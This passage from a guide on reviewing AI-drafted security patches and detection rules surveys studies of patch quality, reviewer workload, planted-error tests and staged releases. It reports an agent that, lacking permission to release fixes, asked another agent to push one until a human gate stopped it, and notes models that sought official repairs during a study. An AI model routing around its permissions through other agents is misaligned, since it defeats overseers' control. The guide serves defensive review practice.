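The name, the address and the printed label all use it, and the label's space grows to 137 bytes. The converter now closes the file whether or not it accepts the letter, and the nightly job records a bad letter and moves on to the next. This patch is longer than the model's two-line draft and changes three programs, so the developers add tests for each problem and rerun the whole set.

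### Why 145 patches passed their tests and were wrong

For *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), Team Atlanta, based at Georgia Tech, gave 63 crashes from the AI Cyber Challenge final to ten combinations of agent program and model. Each agent had three attempts per crash and saw the error output when an attempt failed. The researchers reviewed all 630 resulting patches by hand and found 145 that were wrong even though they compiled, passed the project's tests and stopped the crash.

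| What was wrong | Patches | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 | A correct check followed by an early return that skips later work |
| Treated the symptom | 38 | A larger memory buffer in place of a corrected calculation |
| Check too weak or incomplete | 28 | A size limit that still permits huge allocations |
| Wrong function or data type | 15 | Continued reliance on a length that the attacker supplies |
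| Wrong defensive strategy | 15 | A list of permitted protocols for a feature that should be off |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | A reasonable but imperfect repair |

Some patches appear in more than one row. Changed behaviour is the most common fault and may be the one a security specialist is least likely to notice, because recognising it requires knowing what the software is for.

The attacker-supplied length example comes from a challenge based on Wireshark, a program that displays network traffic, and closely resembles the hospital's flaw. Many agents kept using the length stated in the packet because they failed to identify it as attacker-controlled. When several models make the same mistake, their agreement is no evidence that the patch is right.

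The best configurations correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws (71%), but about a fifth of their patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong. The weakest repaired about 36, and roughly 40% of its passing patches were wrong. An earlier study of the same flaws with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, produced 33 correct repairs. This is clear progress within a year, although the team ran each configuration only once. The newest models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, date from February 2026 and have successors.

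Team Atlanta also asked a model to pick the patch most likely to be correct from several for the same flaw, all of which had passed the automatic checks. Overall, the selected patches did at least as well as those from the best single agent, and three candidates were usually enough. The researchers suggest that comparing patches makes a needless check or a suppressed crash easier to spot. A human reader might also benefit from comparing two or three drafts, but the experiment tested only a model.

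### 1Password's study of six vulnerabilities

The password-management company 1Password chose harder cases. Its *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) covers six flaws in the Linux kernel, Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, the message broker Apache ActiveMQ, and two AI tools, Spring AI and Gemini CLI. The official repair for each required changes in several files, functions or code paths. According to the company's original paper, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, all six flaws became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the repairs in training.

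The researchers tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both with safeguards adjusted for approved defenders. They used three working modes: a single attempt, repeated attempts with a checking program, and free exploration. They combined these with nine prompts for each flaw, which varied in detail and accuracy, and ran every combination 20 times. Two models, six flaws, three modes, nine prompts and 20 runs make 6,480 attempts. The researchers excluded 400 in which a model appeared to have looked for the official repair, and sorted the remaining 6,080 into five classes:

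| Old vulnerability | Other effects | Share of patches |
|---|---|---:|
| Fixed | None | 26.0% |
| Fixed | Wrongly changes the software's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Not fixed | No new vulnerability | 49.3% |
| Fixed | Adds a new vulnerability | 2.3% |
| Not fixed | Adds a new vulnerability | 2.2% |

The company's revised text gives a combined figure of 53.9% for the last three classes. The separate figures come from TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* and add up to slightly less because of rounding. By these figures, patches failed to close every route to the old flaw far more often than they introduced a new one.

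More than a third of the patches in the first two classes were fragile. They blocked the path to the dangerous operation but left the operation in place. In Spring AI, a user's text could reach an evaluator, a component that runs text as a small program. Both models often stopped the known attack by neutralising certain characters in the user's text. An attacker might find characters that the patch had overlooked, so the proper repair was to replace the evaluator with a restricted one.

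According to 1Password's summary page, *Closing the gap between assumption and reality*, 17% of all patches fixed the flaw robustly. Underhill (2026), in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, quotes Keith Hoodlet, who led the research group, as applying the 17% only to the clean fixes. That would make 83% of clean fixes fragile, which is hard to reconcile with a fragile share of 37.5% among all fixes. The summary page's version fits the other figures, because reducing the 26.0% by 37.5% leaves about 16%.

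1Password reports that success varied considerably between the six vulnerabilities, but its summary doesn't give a rate for each. The 26% average could mean that models fixed each flaw about 26% of the time, or that they fixed two flaws 78% of the time and the other four never. More than 6,000 patches make the result precise for these six flaws, but six flaws are too few to make 26% a reliable estimate of the chance that a team's next patch will be good.

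Each attempt, including automatic validation, cost $2.11 on average with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Claude Opus 4.8. At the average success rate, that is roughly $8 to $11 per clean fix. But that money buys about four patches, and the price doesn't include the work of finding the clean one.

### Right and wrong guidance

Developers who ask for a patch often tell the model what seems to have gone wrong. In August, the press reported that 65% of patches succeeded when this guidance was correct. 1Password's page, revised in October 2026, now gives 31%. The figures probably differ because the 31% covers only clean fixes, while the 65% seems to include fixes that changed the software's behaviour.

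The figures for the other conditions support this explanation. Underhill gives the August rates, and Head Topics' *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives two rates for clean fixes:

| Guidance | August "fix success" | Clean fixes | Clean fixes as a share of successes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 65.0% | 31% | 48% |
| None | 50.4% | 24.7% | 49% |
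| Incorrect | 15.2% | 7.4% | 49% |

The last column is almost constant, which is consistent with about half of all fixes being clean whatever the guidance. It also suggests a problem in the revised text, which says that the clean-fix rate falls from 31% to 15% with incorrect guidance. The 15% looks like the old 15.2%, which includes fixes that changed behaviour. If so, the clean-fix rate falls from 31% to 7.4%, and wrong guidance is more harmful than the revised text suggests. This is an inference, and the 7.4% may apply only to prompts that proposed a wrong repair, not to those that gave a wrong cause.

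On both measures, incorrect guidance hurt results more than correct guidance helped. Correct guidance raised the clean-fix rate by about six percentage points over no guidance, while incorrect guidance lowered it by about 17. The models often followed a wrong instruction even when the results of their own commands contradicted it. More detailed prompts raised the August success rate from 51.8% to 76.3% but did little to prevent new vulnerabilities.

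The hospital's developers should therefore give the model what they have observed, such as the crash report and the format's limit on names, and leave out any cause they have only guessed. If they had written "the name buffer is too small", the model might well have returned a larger buffer. Whoever reviews the patch should also see the prompt, because an error in the prompt can explain an error in the patch.

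### Objections to the study

After publication, critics told 1Password that its set-up might have held the models back. The company now says that the first phase imitated constraints a developer might face, including default tool settings, cost limits and possibly wrong guidance, and that these may have limited what the tools could produce. One of the three modes allowed only one attempt. The company says a useful next question is whether stronger verification would change the results. A team that gives a model accurate information, a working test environment and time to retry should expect to do better than the study's average.

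The grading also has problems. Mierczuk and colleagues had both models grade each patch, using a fresh session for the model that wrote it, and averaged the two grades. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post that nevertheless cites the paper section by section, notes that these grades matched the researchers' human review only 65.9% of the time.

The Linux kernel flaw shows one reason. The graders treated the official repair as correct, but it contained an off-by-one error, which the kernel's maintainers corrected in their next change. The researchers found the same error in 248 of the models' patches, and the graders had caught it in only 24. Counting the other 224 as patches that add a flaw would raise the share of patches with new flaws from 4.5% to about 8.2%. In Chrome, around 40% of the patches that used the right general design moved the flaw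 into code that runs later, and the graders passed many of these as clean.

A better set-up might have produced better patches, but the patches that 1Password collected probably deserved lower grades than they received. Comparison with an official repair can also be too strict. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) compares five models on 20 real flaws. Five of its security tests rejected valid alternative repairs, and correcting those tests raised each model's success rate by three to seven percentage points.

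flyingpenguin also objects that the study has no human baseline. Developers working on the same six flaws under the same limits might have made many mistakes too, as the kernel's maintainers did. Without that comparison, the 26% says little about whether to use a model or a person to draft a patch. It is still relevant to whether someone should read the draft.

Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, criticises the scholarship in Mierczuk and colleagues' paper. The paper claims that there is very little prior work, cites only 19 sources, and omits directly relevant research such as Meta's AutoPatchBench. Its "peer review" consisted of comments from three people in the industry. Hussain also refers to a critique by Trail of Bits, OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet. Trail of Bits has an interest in the matter because the paper used two patches from that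 project as a case study. The firm also formerly employed Hussain and, by her account, Mierczuk and both co-authors.

The researchers' stated expectations also changed. In the original paper, they expected more than 30% of patches to fail or introduce new vulnerabilities, which the results confirmed. On the revised page, they hypothesized a success rate above 67%, which the results refuted. These predictions are nearly opposite, so neither makes the result more convincing.

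Both models have successors. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* noted in August that the researchers had not tested Claude Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol. Team Atlanta's comparison over time suggests that newer models would do better, but it doesn't show how much better they would do on flaws this complex. 1Password has released its software and all 6,480 patches, so a team can run its current model on vulnerabilities it has already repaired and compare the results with its own repairs.

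### Flaw types that need closer reading

*Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) examined 319 patches for 64 vulnerabilities in Java programs. Gemini Flash, a small Google model, wrote five patches for each vulnerability, and one patch was excluded for technical reasons. The model was given the vulnerable code and the type of flaw, but it could not run anything or try again. The paper gives the model version as 2.0 in one place and 3.0 elsewhere, and Google has since released several newer versions. The overall success rate of 24.8% is therefore a poor guide to current models, but the kinds of failure are still informative for reviewers deciding which patches to spend limited time on.

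| Result | Patches | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Secure, and all functional tests pass | 79 | 24.8% |
| Insecure, and some functional tests fail | 164 | 51.4% |
| Does not compile | 42 | 13.2% |
| Insecure, but all functional tests pass | 33 | 10.3% |
| Secure, but some functional tests fail | 1 | 0.3% |

Reviewers are most likely to miss the 33 patches that passed the functional tests but left the flaw open, because a team without a test attack would have seen only passing results.

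The 51.4% may overstate how often the model broke the software. The patches passed 83% of the functional tests on average, and the median patch passed 99.9%, so many of the 164 probably failed only one or two tests. If the test suite included the security test, a patch that only left the flaw open would also have counted as breaking the software.

Success depended strongly on the type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Patches | Fully correct |
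|---|---:|---:|
| Infinite loop | 40 | 45% |
| Unsafe reading of XML files | 25 | 40% |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 25 | 20% |
| Cross-site scripting | 30 | 17% |
| Permissions | 20 | 15% |
| Input validation | 40 | 0% |

Al-Maamari suggests that a model can often tell from the code alone how a loop should end, but checking input requires knowing what the application should accept. The hospital's first draft failed for this reason, since nothing in the converter's code showed that a name could have 128 bytes. Among the permission flaws, 35% of patches passed the functional tests but were still insecure. That is only seven patches for four vulnerabilities, so the exact percentage means little, but access control is worth a second look. Ordinary tests mostly check that permitted users can get in, so a patch can pass them while also letting in users who should be kept out.

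Flaws with larger official fixes were harder for the model, but the length and complexity of the vulnerable code made no detectable difference. A very short patch for a problem that spans several files is therefore a reason for suspicion.

Al-Maamari also concludes that asking the model to improve a failed patch is unlikely to help, because almost no patches came close to success. This evidence is weak because the security test gives only a pass or a fail, so a patch one line short of a repair got the same score as a useless one. In Wei and colleagues' PatchEval, Gemini 2.5 Pro more than doubled its repairs when it was shown which tests had failed and allowed to try again.

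### New flaws in repairs of ordinary bugs

A patch can also create a vulnerability, even when the original bug had nothing to do with security. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) looked for such vulnerabilities using SWE-bench, a collection of bug reports and feature requests from Python projects, each with the change the developers made in response. They had Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, write patches for more than 20,000 of these issues, and gave it the files the developers had changed.

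To find new vulnerabilities, they scanned each file before and after the patch with three analysis tools. They kept a file only if at least two tools reported something new in it, and one researcher then examined every remaining report.

| | Llama 3.3 | Developers |
|---|---:|---:|
| New warnings from the three tools | 1,440 | 1,398 |
| Left after two tools had to agree | 185 | 17 |
| Confirmed by the researcher | 135 | 12 |

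The model and the developers looked equally safe based on raw scanner warnings, but after checking, the model had introduced 11 times as many vulnerabilities as the developers. A reviewer who only compares the number of warnings before and after a patch could therefore miss a large difference. The confirmed flaws affected 131 issues, or about 0.6% of the total, but this is a minimum because the filter discards anything that only one tool can detect.

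Llama 3.3 is an old model, and the gap was much smaller for a newer one. On the 2,294 issues in the collection's test set, GPT-5.4 nano, a small commercial model, introduced three confirmed vulnerabilities, compared with nine for Llama 3.3 and two for the developers. These counts are too low to tell whether the newer model is as safe as the developers. Sajadi and colleagues also checked published patches from four agent systems, at least three of which ran on Claude models from 2024 or early 2025. Three of the systems introduced two to four vulnerabilities each. The fourth, OpenHands, introduced 44, but 35 of those came from three issues. For one of those issues, it produced a change more than 500,000 lines long.

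Some of the new flaws are easy to recognise when reading the code. Llama 3.3's patch for Qiskit, a quantum computing library, ran user-supplied text as program code, whereas the developers' version strictly filtered the text first. Another issue asked for stronger protection of stored passwords. The model replaced the project's existing method with its own, which used an algorithm that lets attackers test guesses much faster, and added a password check based on MD5, which is weaker still. The patch appeared to do what the issue asked but made passwords less safe. A reader should ask for a reason whenever a patch replaces one of the project's own security functions.

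Vulnerable patches tended to change more files. Most of Llama 3.3's vulnerable patches came from bug reports that lacked a code example, a description of the correct behaviour or the steps to reproduce the problem. Before requesting a patch, the hospital can therefore complete the report and ask for the smallest change that meets the requirements. Text supplied by outsiders, such as a bug report, can also lead a repair model to write an unsafe patch that passes the tests.

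## Organising the people who review

All these checks need a reviewer with the time, knowledge and authority to carry them out. A reviewer who lacks any of these can still click "approve", so approval is a real check only if the reviewer had a fair chance of finding a fault and was free to act on it.

### Who reviews which draft

The hospital sends each draft to the person most likely to know why it might be wrong:

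| Draft | Reviewer | What this person knows | Whom to ask as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rule | Detection engineer, who maintains the hospital's rules | Field names, older rules, how many alerts the analysts can handle | The operator of the monitored system, about scheduled jobs |
| Patch | Code owner, the developer responsible for that part of the software | Intended behaviour, other programs that use the code | The referrals office, about unusual letters |
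| Exploit path or dismissal | System operator, who runs the live service | Accounts, permissions, network connections | The security lead, about what an attacker could do |

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of merged open-source pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. A hospital would want these contributors to get more scrutiny than core members.

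HackerOne, a security company that sells an AI code-checking tool, matches reviewers to code in more detail. Mateer's *Scaling Expert Oversight of AI* describes a network of over 600 engineers, with their skills recorded in more than 140 categories. They finish most manual checks within 90 minutes of a pull request being opened. This is the vendor's own account, and it doesn't measure how many faults the engineers find. The tool also calls in an engineer only when its model has low confidence, so a mistake made with high confidence may never reach a person. The hospital should choose what people review by its possible consequences, not by the model's confidence.

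Whoever requests a draft should not approve it, because they chose what to tell the model and may already believe its explanation. In a small team, two people can each approve the drafts the other requested. The hospital enforces this rule in its repository settings and does not let AI accounts approve anything.

Anthropic learned that AI agents need the same separation. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, describes an agent that investigates incidents but has no permission to release fixes. After a model upgrade, it asked another agent that could write code to push a fix. A human review gate stopped the change. Clinton concludes that a team should restrict what each agent can access, including other agents, rather than rely on the instructions it is given.

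### What the reviewer does before approving

Before opening the draft, the reviewer reads the crash report and the existing code. They then take about five minutes to write down the likely cause, what a repair must do and what would make them reject one. For a detection rule, they list the events that the attack should leave in the telemetry. For a dismissal, they note whether they think an attacker could reach the flaw.

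These notes reduce the influence of the model's answer but don't remove it. In the pathology study described earlier, experts recorded a first judgement and still abandoned a correct one in about 7% of assessments. The notes at least show when reviewers change their minds, and the hospital asks them to write down why.

Reviewers also need to agree on what counts as a good repair. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), three Google researchers judged 52 patches for five bugs, each using their own list of requirements. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed about root causes and whether unnecessary changes were acceptable. Three new raters who used common lists of requirements reached 0.66. The hospital's reviewers should therefore agree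 on the requirements first and then each judge the patch separately.

A written list also guards against reviewers' assumptions about AI. In the eye-tracking study by Khojah and colleagues, 12 of the 32 practitioners changed what they looked for when the code was labelled as AI-written. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors and concentrated on readability and consistency.

Each draft has to arrive with evidence. An exploit-path analysis needs evidence for each claim. A detection rule needs the staged attack that triggered it and the number of alerts it raised in the replay. A patch needs tests that failed before the patch and pass after it. The requester also attaches the prompt and the model version. If any of this is missing, the reviewer returns the draft unread.

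*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found that 61.1% reported requiring more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. For AI-written changes, 55.2% counted their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence, compared with 28.5% for human-written changes. Rahman and colleagues recommend that tools separate model-generated claims from what a person has validated. This separation matters because a model can produce both the patch and a convincing account of tests that nobody has repeated.

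Reviewers must be able to reject a draft without writing a better one. If rejecting a draft means an afternoon's work, they have a strong reason to approve it. The finding stays open after a rejection, and the requester arranges a new draft or a temporary mitigation.

A named approver may also check more carefully. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites experiments by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for a decision verified more and showed less automation bias. The paper proposes that an independent auditor choose a piece of an AI company's work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. The hospital can try a small version by having the security lead pick one approved draft a month and ask the approver to explain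 it.

### The review record for the converter patch

The hospital keeps one page for each decision. This one covers the final version of the converter patch:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | Developer A; prompt and model version saved with the patch |
| Purpose | Stop the converter from copying more bytes than a letter contains or the destination can hold |
| Level | 3, because patients depend on the service |
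| First judgement, before opening the draft | Code owner B: "The converter trusts a length that the sender supplies. Every such copy needs a check. Names of up to 128 bytes must still work." |
| Evidence that hospital staff reproduced | The proof of concept crashes the old converter but not the new one. Regression and developer's tests pass. All 50,000 stored letters convert. |
| Faults in earlier versions | Version 1 rejected 12 genuine letters. Version 2 left the address unchecked, could overflow the printed label, let one bad letter stop the nightly job, and left files open. |
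| Not confirmed | Whether an attacker could take control of the old converter; a day's tests produced only a crash |
| Not tested | Performance at the busiest hour |
| Impact | The referrals office will receive notices about rejected letters |
| Second reviewer | Developer C, who judged the patch before seeing B's verdict: accept |
| Decision | B approves the code; service owner D approves a staged release |
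| Reopen if | The letter format changes, or the fuzzer finds a new crash |
| Review time | B 50 minutes, C 35 minutes |

If the service slows down at the busiest hour, the team can see from the record that nobody tested for this. The hospital fills in the same page for rejected drafts and dismissed findings so that it can see which mistakes the model repeats and find the reason for a dismissal when circumstances change.

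### When drafts outnumber reviewers

The converter patch took 85 minutes to review, but a simple alert rule takes much less time. Suppose the model produces 60 drafts a day that need an average of 20 minutes each, or 20 hours of review in total. Three reviewers with four hours each have 12 hours, enough for 36 drafts. Checking the other 24 would take two more reviewers.

If the hospital can't find two more, it has four main choices. To compare them, suppose that 20 of the 60 drafts are at level 3 or 4 and always get a full review. Suppose also that 10% of all drafts are faulty and that reviewers catch 70% of the faulty ones they examine.

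| Choice for the other 24 | Drafts dealt with a day (released or rejected) | Faulty drafts released a day | Main cost |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Let them wait | 36 | 1.1 | The backlog grows by 24 a day |
| Review a random 16 of the 40 lower-level drafts and release the rest | 60 | 3.5 | More faults in minor systems |
| Automate enough checks to cut each review to 12 minutes | 60 | 1.8 | Building and maintaining the tests |
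| Produce only 36 drafts | 36 | 1.1 | 24 problems get no draft |

Letting drafts wait works for a short surge, but after 20 working days at this rate the backlog would be 480 drafts, more than 13 days' work. Anthropic's Project Glasswing has such a backlog. VulnCheck calculated that only 9.8% of the project's findings had reached a maintainer after five months, and Anthropic called human triage and review the rate-limiting step.

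Sampling releases the largest number of faulty drafts, but the extra ones are all at levels 1 and 2. If the hospital instead left 24 randomly chosen drafts unchecked, the total would be the same, but faulty drafts at levels 3 and 4 would reach production about twice as often (1.2 a day instead of 0.6). A random sample also lets the team estimate how many of the unreviewed drafts are faulty, which it couldn't do from a sample of drafts that look suspicious.

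Automation is the best choice in the table if reviewers still catch 70% of the faults in 12 minutes. They might if software has already built the patch, run the tests and replayed the rule. The danger is that busy reviewers will cut their time to 12 minutes even when no software has done the work they used to do in the other eight.

Producing fewer drafts loses less useful work than it seems if many are duplicates. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* describes a team that ran more AI agents in parallel and got "tons of issues", mostly duplicates. Simpler drafts may also help reviewers. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Labelling the code as written by a person or by AI made no statistically supported difference.

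The hospital should automate what it can, cap the number of drafts at what remains manageable, and sample only at level 1.

### How one company's reviewers coped

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized software company that began producing more code than its reviewers could handle. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company met the goal in the tenth month. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

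| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 100 | 310 |
| People acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 100 | 150 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| With an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages don't show how much the volume grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were later 310. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, but fell as a share of the total. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many without comment. A reviewer who approved a change without comment may have read it, but left no evidence of having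 done so.

A study by He and colleagues found that pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than comparable ones by the same author in the same month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found the opposite on average for the AI agents it compared with human developers, and suggests that agents may get narrower tasks. The 20% figure allows for the size of each change, but AI-written changes may also be harder in ways that size does not capture.

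Other studies also disagree about how much work each change causes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code, while He and colleagues found no difference in rounds. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its GitHub data received no review, and that when people took part, they were often steering an AI agent instead of evaluating its code. A team that counts human comments as reviews may therefore overestimate its oversight.

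### What flat merge and revert rates show

At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that developers merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, also fell a little.

The merge rate shows that the extra work went into the product instead of piling up. It provides almost no evidence of quality, because it counts the reviewers' own decisions and would have been even higher if they had approved everything without looking.

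The revert rate is better evidence. If careless approvals had let through many changes that broke the product at once, developers would probably have undone more of them. He and colleagues therefore see no sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out slower damage. There are three reasons for caution:

- A steady share of a growing total means more failures. If 2% of 1,000 changes are reverts, that is 20 a month. At 3,100 changes, it is 62.
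- Developers often repair a bad change with another change. After an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository within 7 or 14 days. But the researchers couldn't see whether a fix touched the same files.
- Nobody reverts a fault that nobody has noticed.

The last point matters most for security. If the hospital had released a converter that sometimes copied part of one patient's letter into another's, the service would have kept running and the revert rate would have stayed at zero.

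The flat rates don't show that human review was useless either. AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or developers may have tested more. To find out what reviewers miss, a team needs to give them drafts with faults the team already knows about.

### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

The hospital's security lead prepares 20 faulty drafts and mixes them into the ordinary queue over two months. The reviewers know about the test but don't know which drafts belong to it. The lead keeps a list of the planted drafts and blocks their release, even if a reviewer approves them.

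The most realistic faults are past mistakes. The lead can disguise the exclusion that ignored any command containing "cleanup", the patch that left files open, and the dismissal that didn't account for the nightly transfers. The queue also needs the usual number of good drafts, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 20 faults.

Suppose the reviewers catch 14 of the 20, or 70%. The Wilson formula, a standard method for small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval. For a measured share p, a sample of n and z = 1.96, it is:

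(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If reviewers catch 14 of the 20 faults in a test, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 48% to 85%. They might be missing half of all similar faults, or only one in seven. Catching 56 of 80 would narrow the interval to between 59% and 79%. One round is too imprecise to rank individuals, and using the test to punish people would encourage them to reject anything doubtful.

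The results by type are even less certain but may show where to look:

| Planted fault | Planted | Caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patches | 8 | 7 |
| Detection rules | 6 | 5 |
| Wrong dismissals | 6 | 2 |

The interval for dismissals runs from about 10% to 70%. False reassurance also did the most harm in Bono's phishing trial, so the hospital has reason to act on this result before it has more data. It can have two people review each dismissal. If each independently caught 70% of the wrong ones, together they would catch 91%. But they may miss the same ones for the same reason, so the lead should give both reviewers some planted wrong dismissals and count how many at least one of them catches.

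### Whether people should have the final word

Clinton argues that human code review was never a reliable standard, since human-reviewed software still ships with vulnerabilities. Claude now writes about 80% of the code that Anthropic merges. Several AI reviewers with separate tasks examine each change. People review regulated or critical code, along with a sample of automatically approved changes, weighted towards riskier ones. New AI reviewers can only post comments for human approval until they have earned trust, and staff test them by trying to insert malicious changes.

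Clinton estimates that these automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Intercom, another software company, approves 19% of its pull requests automatically and reports 35% less downtime from breaking changes. These figures come from a company that sells AI models, and they don't show how much of the improvement came from AI review or how many faults the AI reviewers missed.

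Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured the misses. They gave three Claude models 90 AI-written patches for Django, a framework for building websites. All the patches had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 of them were wrong by a stricter standard. The AI reviewers could read the code and run their own tests. These are the results at the highest of three effort settings:

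| AI reviewer | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 | 2 | $0.120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 | 3 | $0.047 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28 | 4 | $0.008 |

At the lowest setting, the models accepted between 36 and 43 of the wrong patches. Shen works for a company whose product runs an AI review before every push, so the researchers had no obvious reason to make AI reviewers look weak.

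An AI reviewer's rejection is more informative than its approval. Suppose 167 of 1,000 patches are wrong, close to the share among Django patches in the benchmark. At Opus's rates, the reviewer would reject about 91 wrong patches and 48 correct ones, so about two-thirds of its rejections would be right. Of the patches it approved, 91% would be correct, compared with 83% before review. The hospital can therefore let an AI reviewer send drafts back, but should not count it as one of the reviewers required at level 3.

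Asking the same model to repeat a review may add nothing. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus's reviews, none of the verdicts changed. In a side test, all three models accepted the same two wrong patches at every effort setting. These results suggest that models from one family sometimes share biases and blind spots, although Clinton says that separate review agents don't.

However, the label "wrong" is uncertain for 32 of the 55 patches, because the original bug report may not have required what the stricter test checked. Accepting some of them may have been reasonable. A Claude model made this assessment, and Shen and colleagues say a person should repeat it. The experiment also had no human reviewers. People might have accepted just as many wrong patches, as Eladawy and colleagues' students did when they received deceptive suggestions.

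Other tests of AI reviewers are also mixed:

- In *Broken by Default* (2026), models recognised 70 of 89 vulnerable pieces of code that they had written themselves. Every piece was vulnerable, so the test could not reveal false alarms.
- *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) reports that existing AI reviewers comment too much on style and too little on correctness and security.
- Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a process in which AI agents wrote code, reviewed it and responded to the comments. The reviewers raised legitimate problems, but the average score did not change significantly.
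- Shi and colleagues gave an AI judge human-edited requirements for each repair. Of the patches that it called valid, 65% were valid according to the human raters' final verdicts. People had to correct 44 of the 50 lists of requirements that the model had drafted.

There is less evidence on rules, apart from Chakraborty and colleagues' small comparison of an AI grader with people.

The case for human review is strongest when the question is what the software should do. Anthropic's guide describes a scan in which the developers dismissed 40% of the findings as false positives. The bugs were real and the proofs of concept worked, but the findings depended on attacks the project did not try to prevent. One security chief said the model had "good context of the code, but not good context of us". In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers judged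 296 AI-written pull requests and would have rejected many that passed the automatic tests.

People can also be held accountable for a decision. Bodkin and colleagues go further and call approval without comprehension meaningless. But accountability doesn't ensure that a reviewer finds faults. A tired reviewer who signs 60 drafts a day is responsible for all of them, but does little to make the hospital's patients safer.

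Anthropic's advice to 1Password combines the two positions. It recommends running patches to verify them, not just inspecting them, and keeping experts as the final reviewers "at current model capabilities". Wei and colleagues also consider running the code more reliable, partly because AI judges sometimes reject a good repair that looks different from the official one. At the hospital, people therefore decide what the converter should do, software tests whether it does, and the code owner makes the final decision.

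The hospital can test this arrangement by also giving the 20 planted drafts to an AI reviewer. If the AI catches 16 and the people catch 14, the difference could easily be chance. But if the AI catches four of the six that the people missed, the two together catch 18, and the hospital should use both even though it can't tell which is better.

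## Releasing in stages and undoing a bad change

The hospital's service owner has approved a staged release of the converter patch, and the shell rule is ready to go live as an alert. Both approvals are based on tests with copies and old data, and production can differ from either. For example, nobody has tested the converter at the busiest hour. A staged release limits the damage from such gaps if the team decides beforehand what to measure and what result will make it stop.

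Cloudflare runs a network that carries and filters traffic for many websites. Each team that releases software there must define the measurements that show success or failure, the order of the release and the steps to take if it fails. An automatic system then follows this plan, checks each step and undoes the release if a check fails (Cloudflare, 2026).

### Stages for the shell rule

| Stage | Measurements | Stop if | Who can stop it | Tested way back |
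|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert only, 30 days | False alerts a day; minutes per alert; a weekly staged attack | Analysts get more than three false alerts in a day, or a staged attack raises none | Analyst on duty | Switch the rule off |
| Limited blocking, 14 working days | Shells stopped; letters waiting | The rule stops a legitimate shell, or letters wait more than ten minutes | Analyst or service operator on duty | Return to alert only |
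| General use | The same, with a monthly staged attack | The same | The same | Return to alert only |

The team has already replayed the rule on past telemetry, but a replay doesn't show how long analysts need for each alert or whether live events arrive late. If the live month is as quiet as the replayed one, the hospital will have 60 days without a false alert. By the earlier rule of thumb, false alerts should then occur on fewer than about 5% of days. That rate is acceptable for a rule that only alerts, but one that blocks could still interrupt the service as often as every 20 days.

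The hospital therefore lets the rule stop the shell at first but not disconnect the machine, and only during working hours, when someone can react. Blocking also makes the rule a level 3 draft, so it needs a second reviewer and the service owner's approval before this stage.

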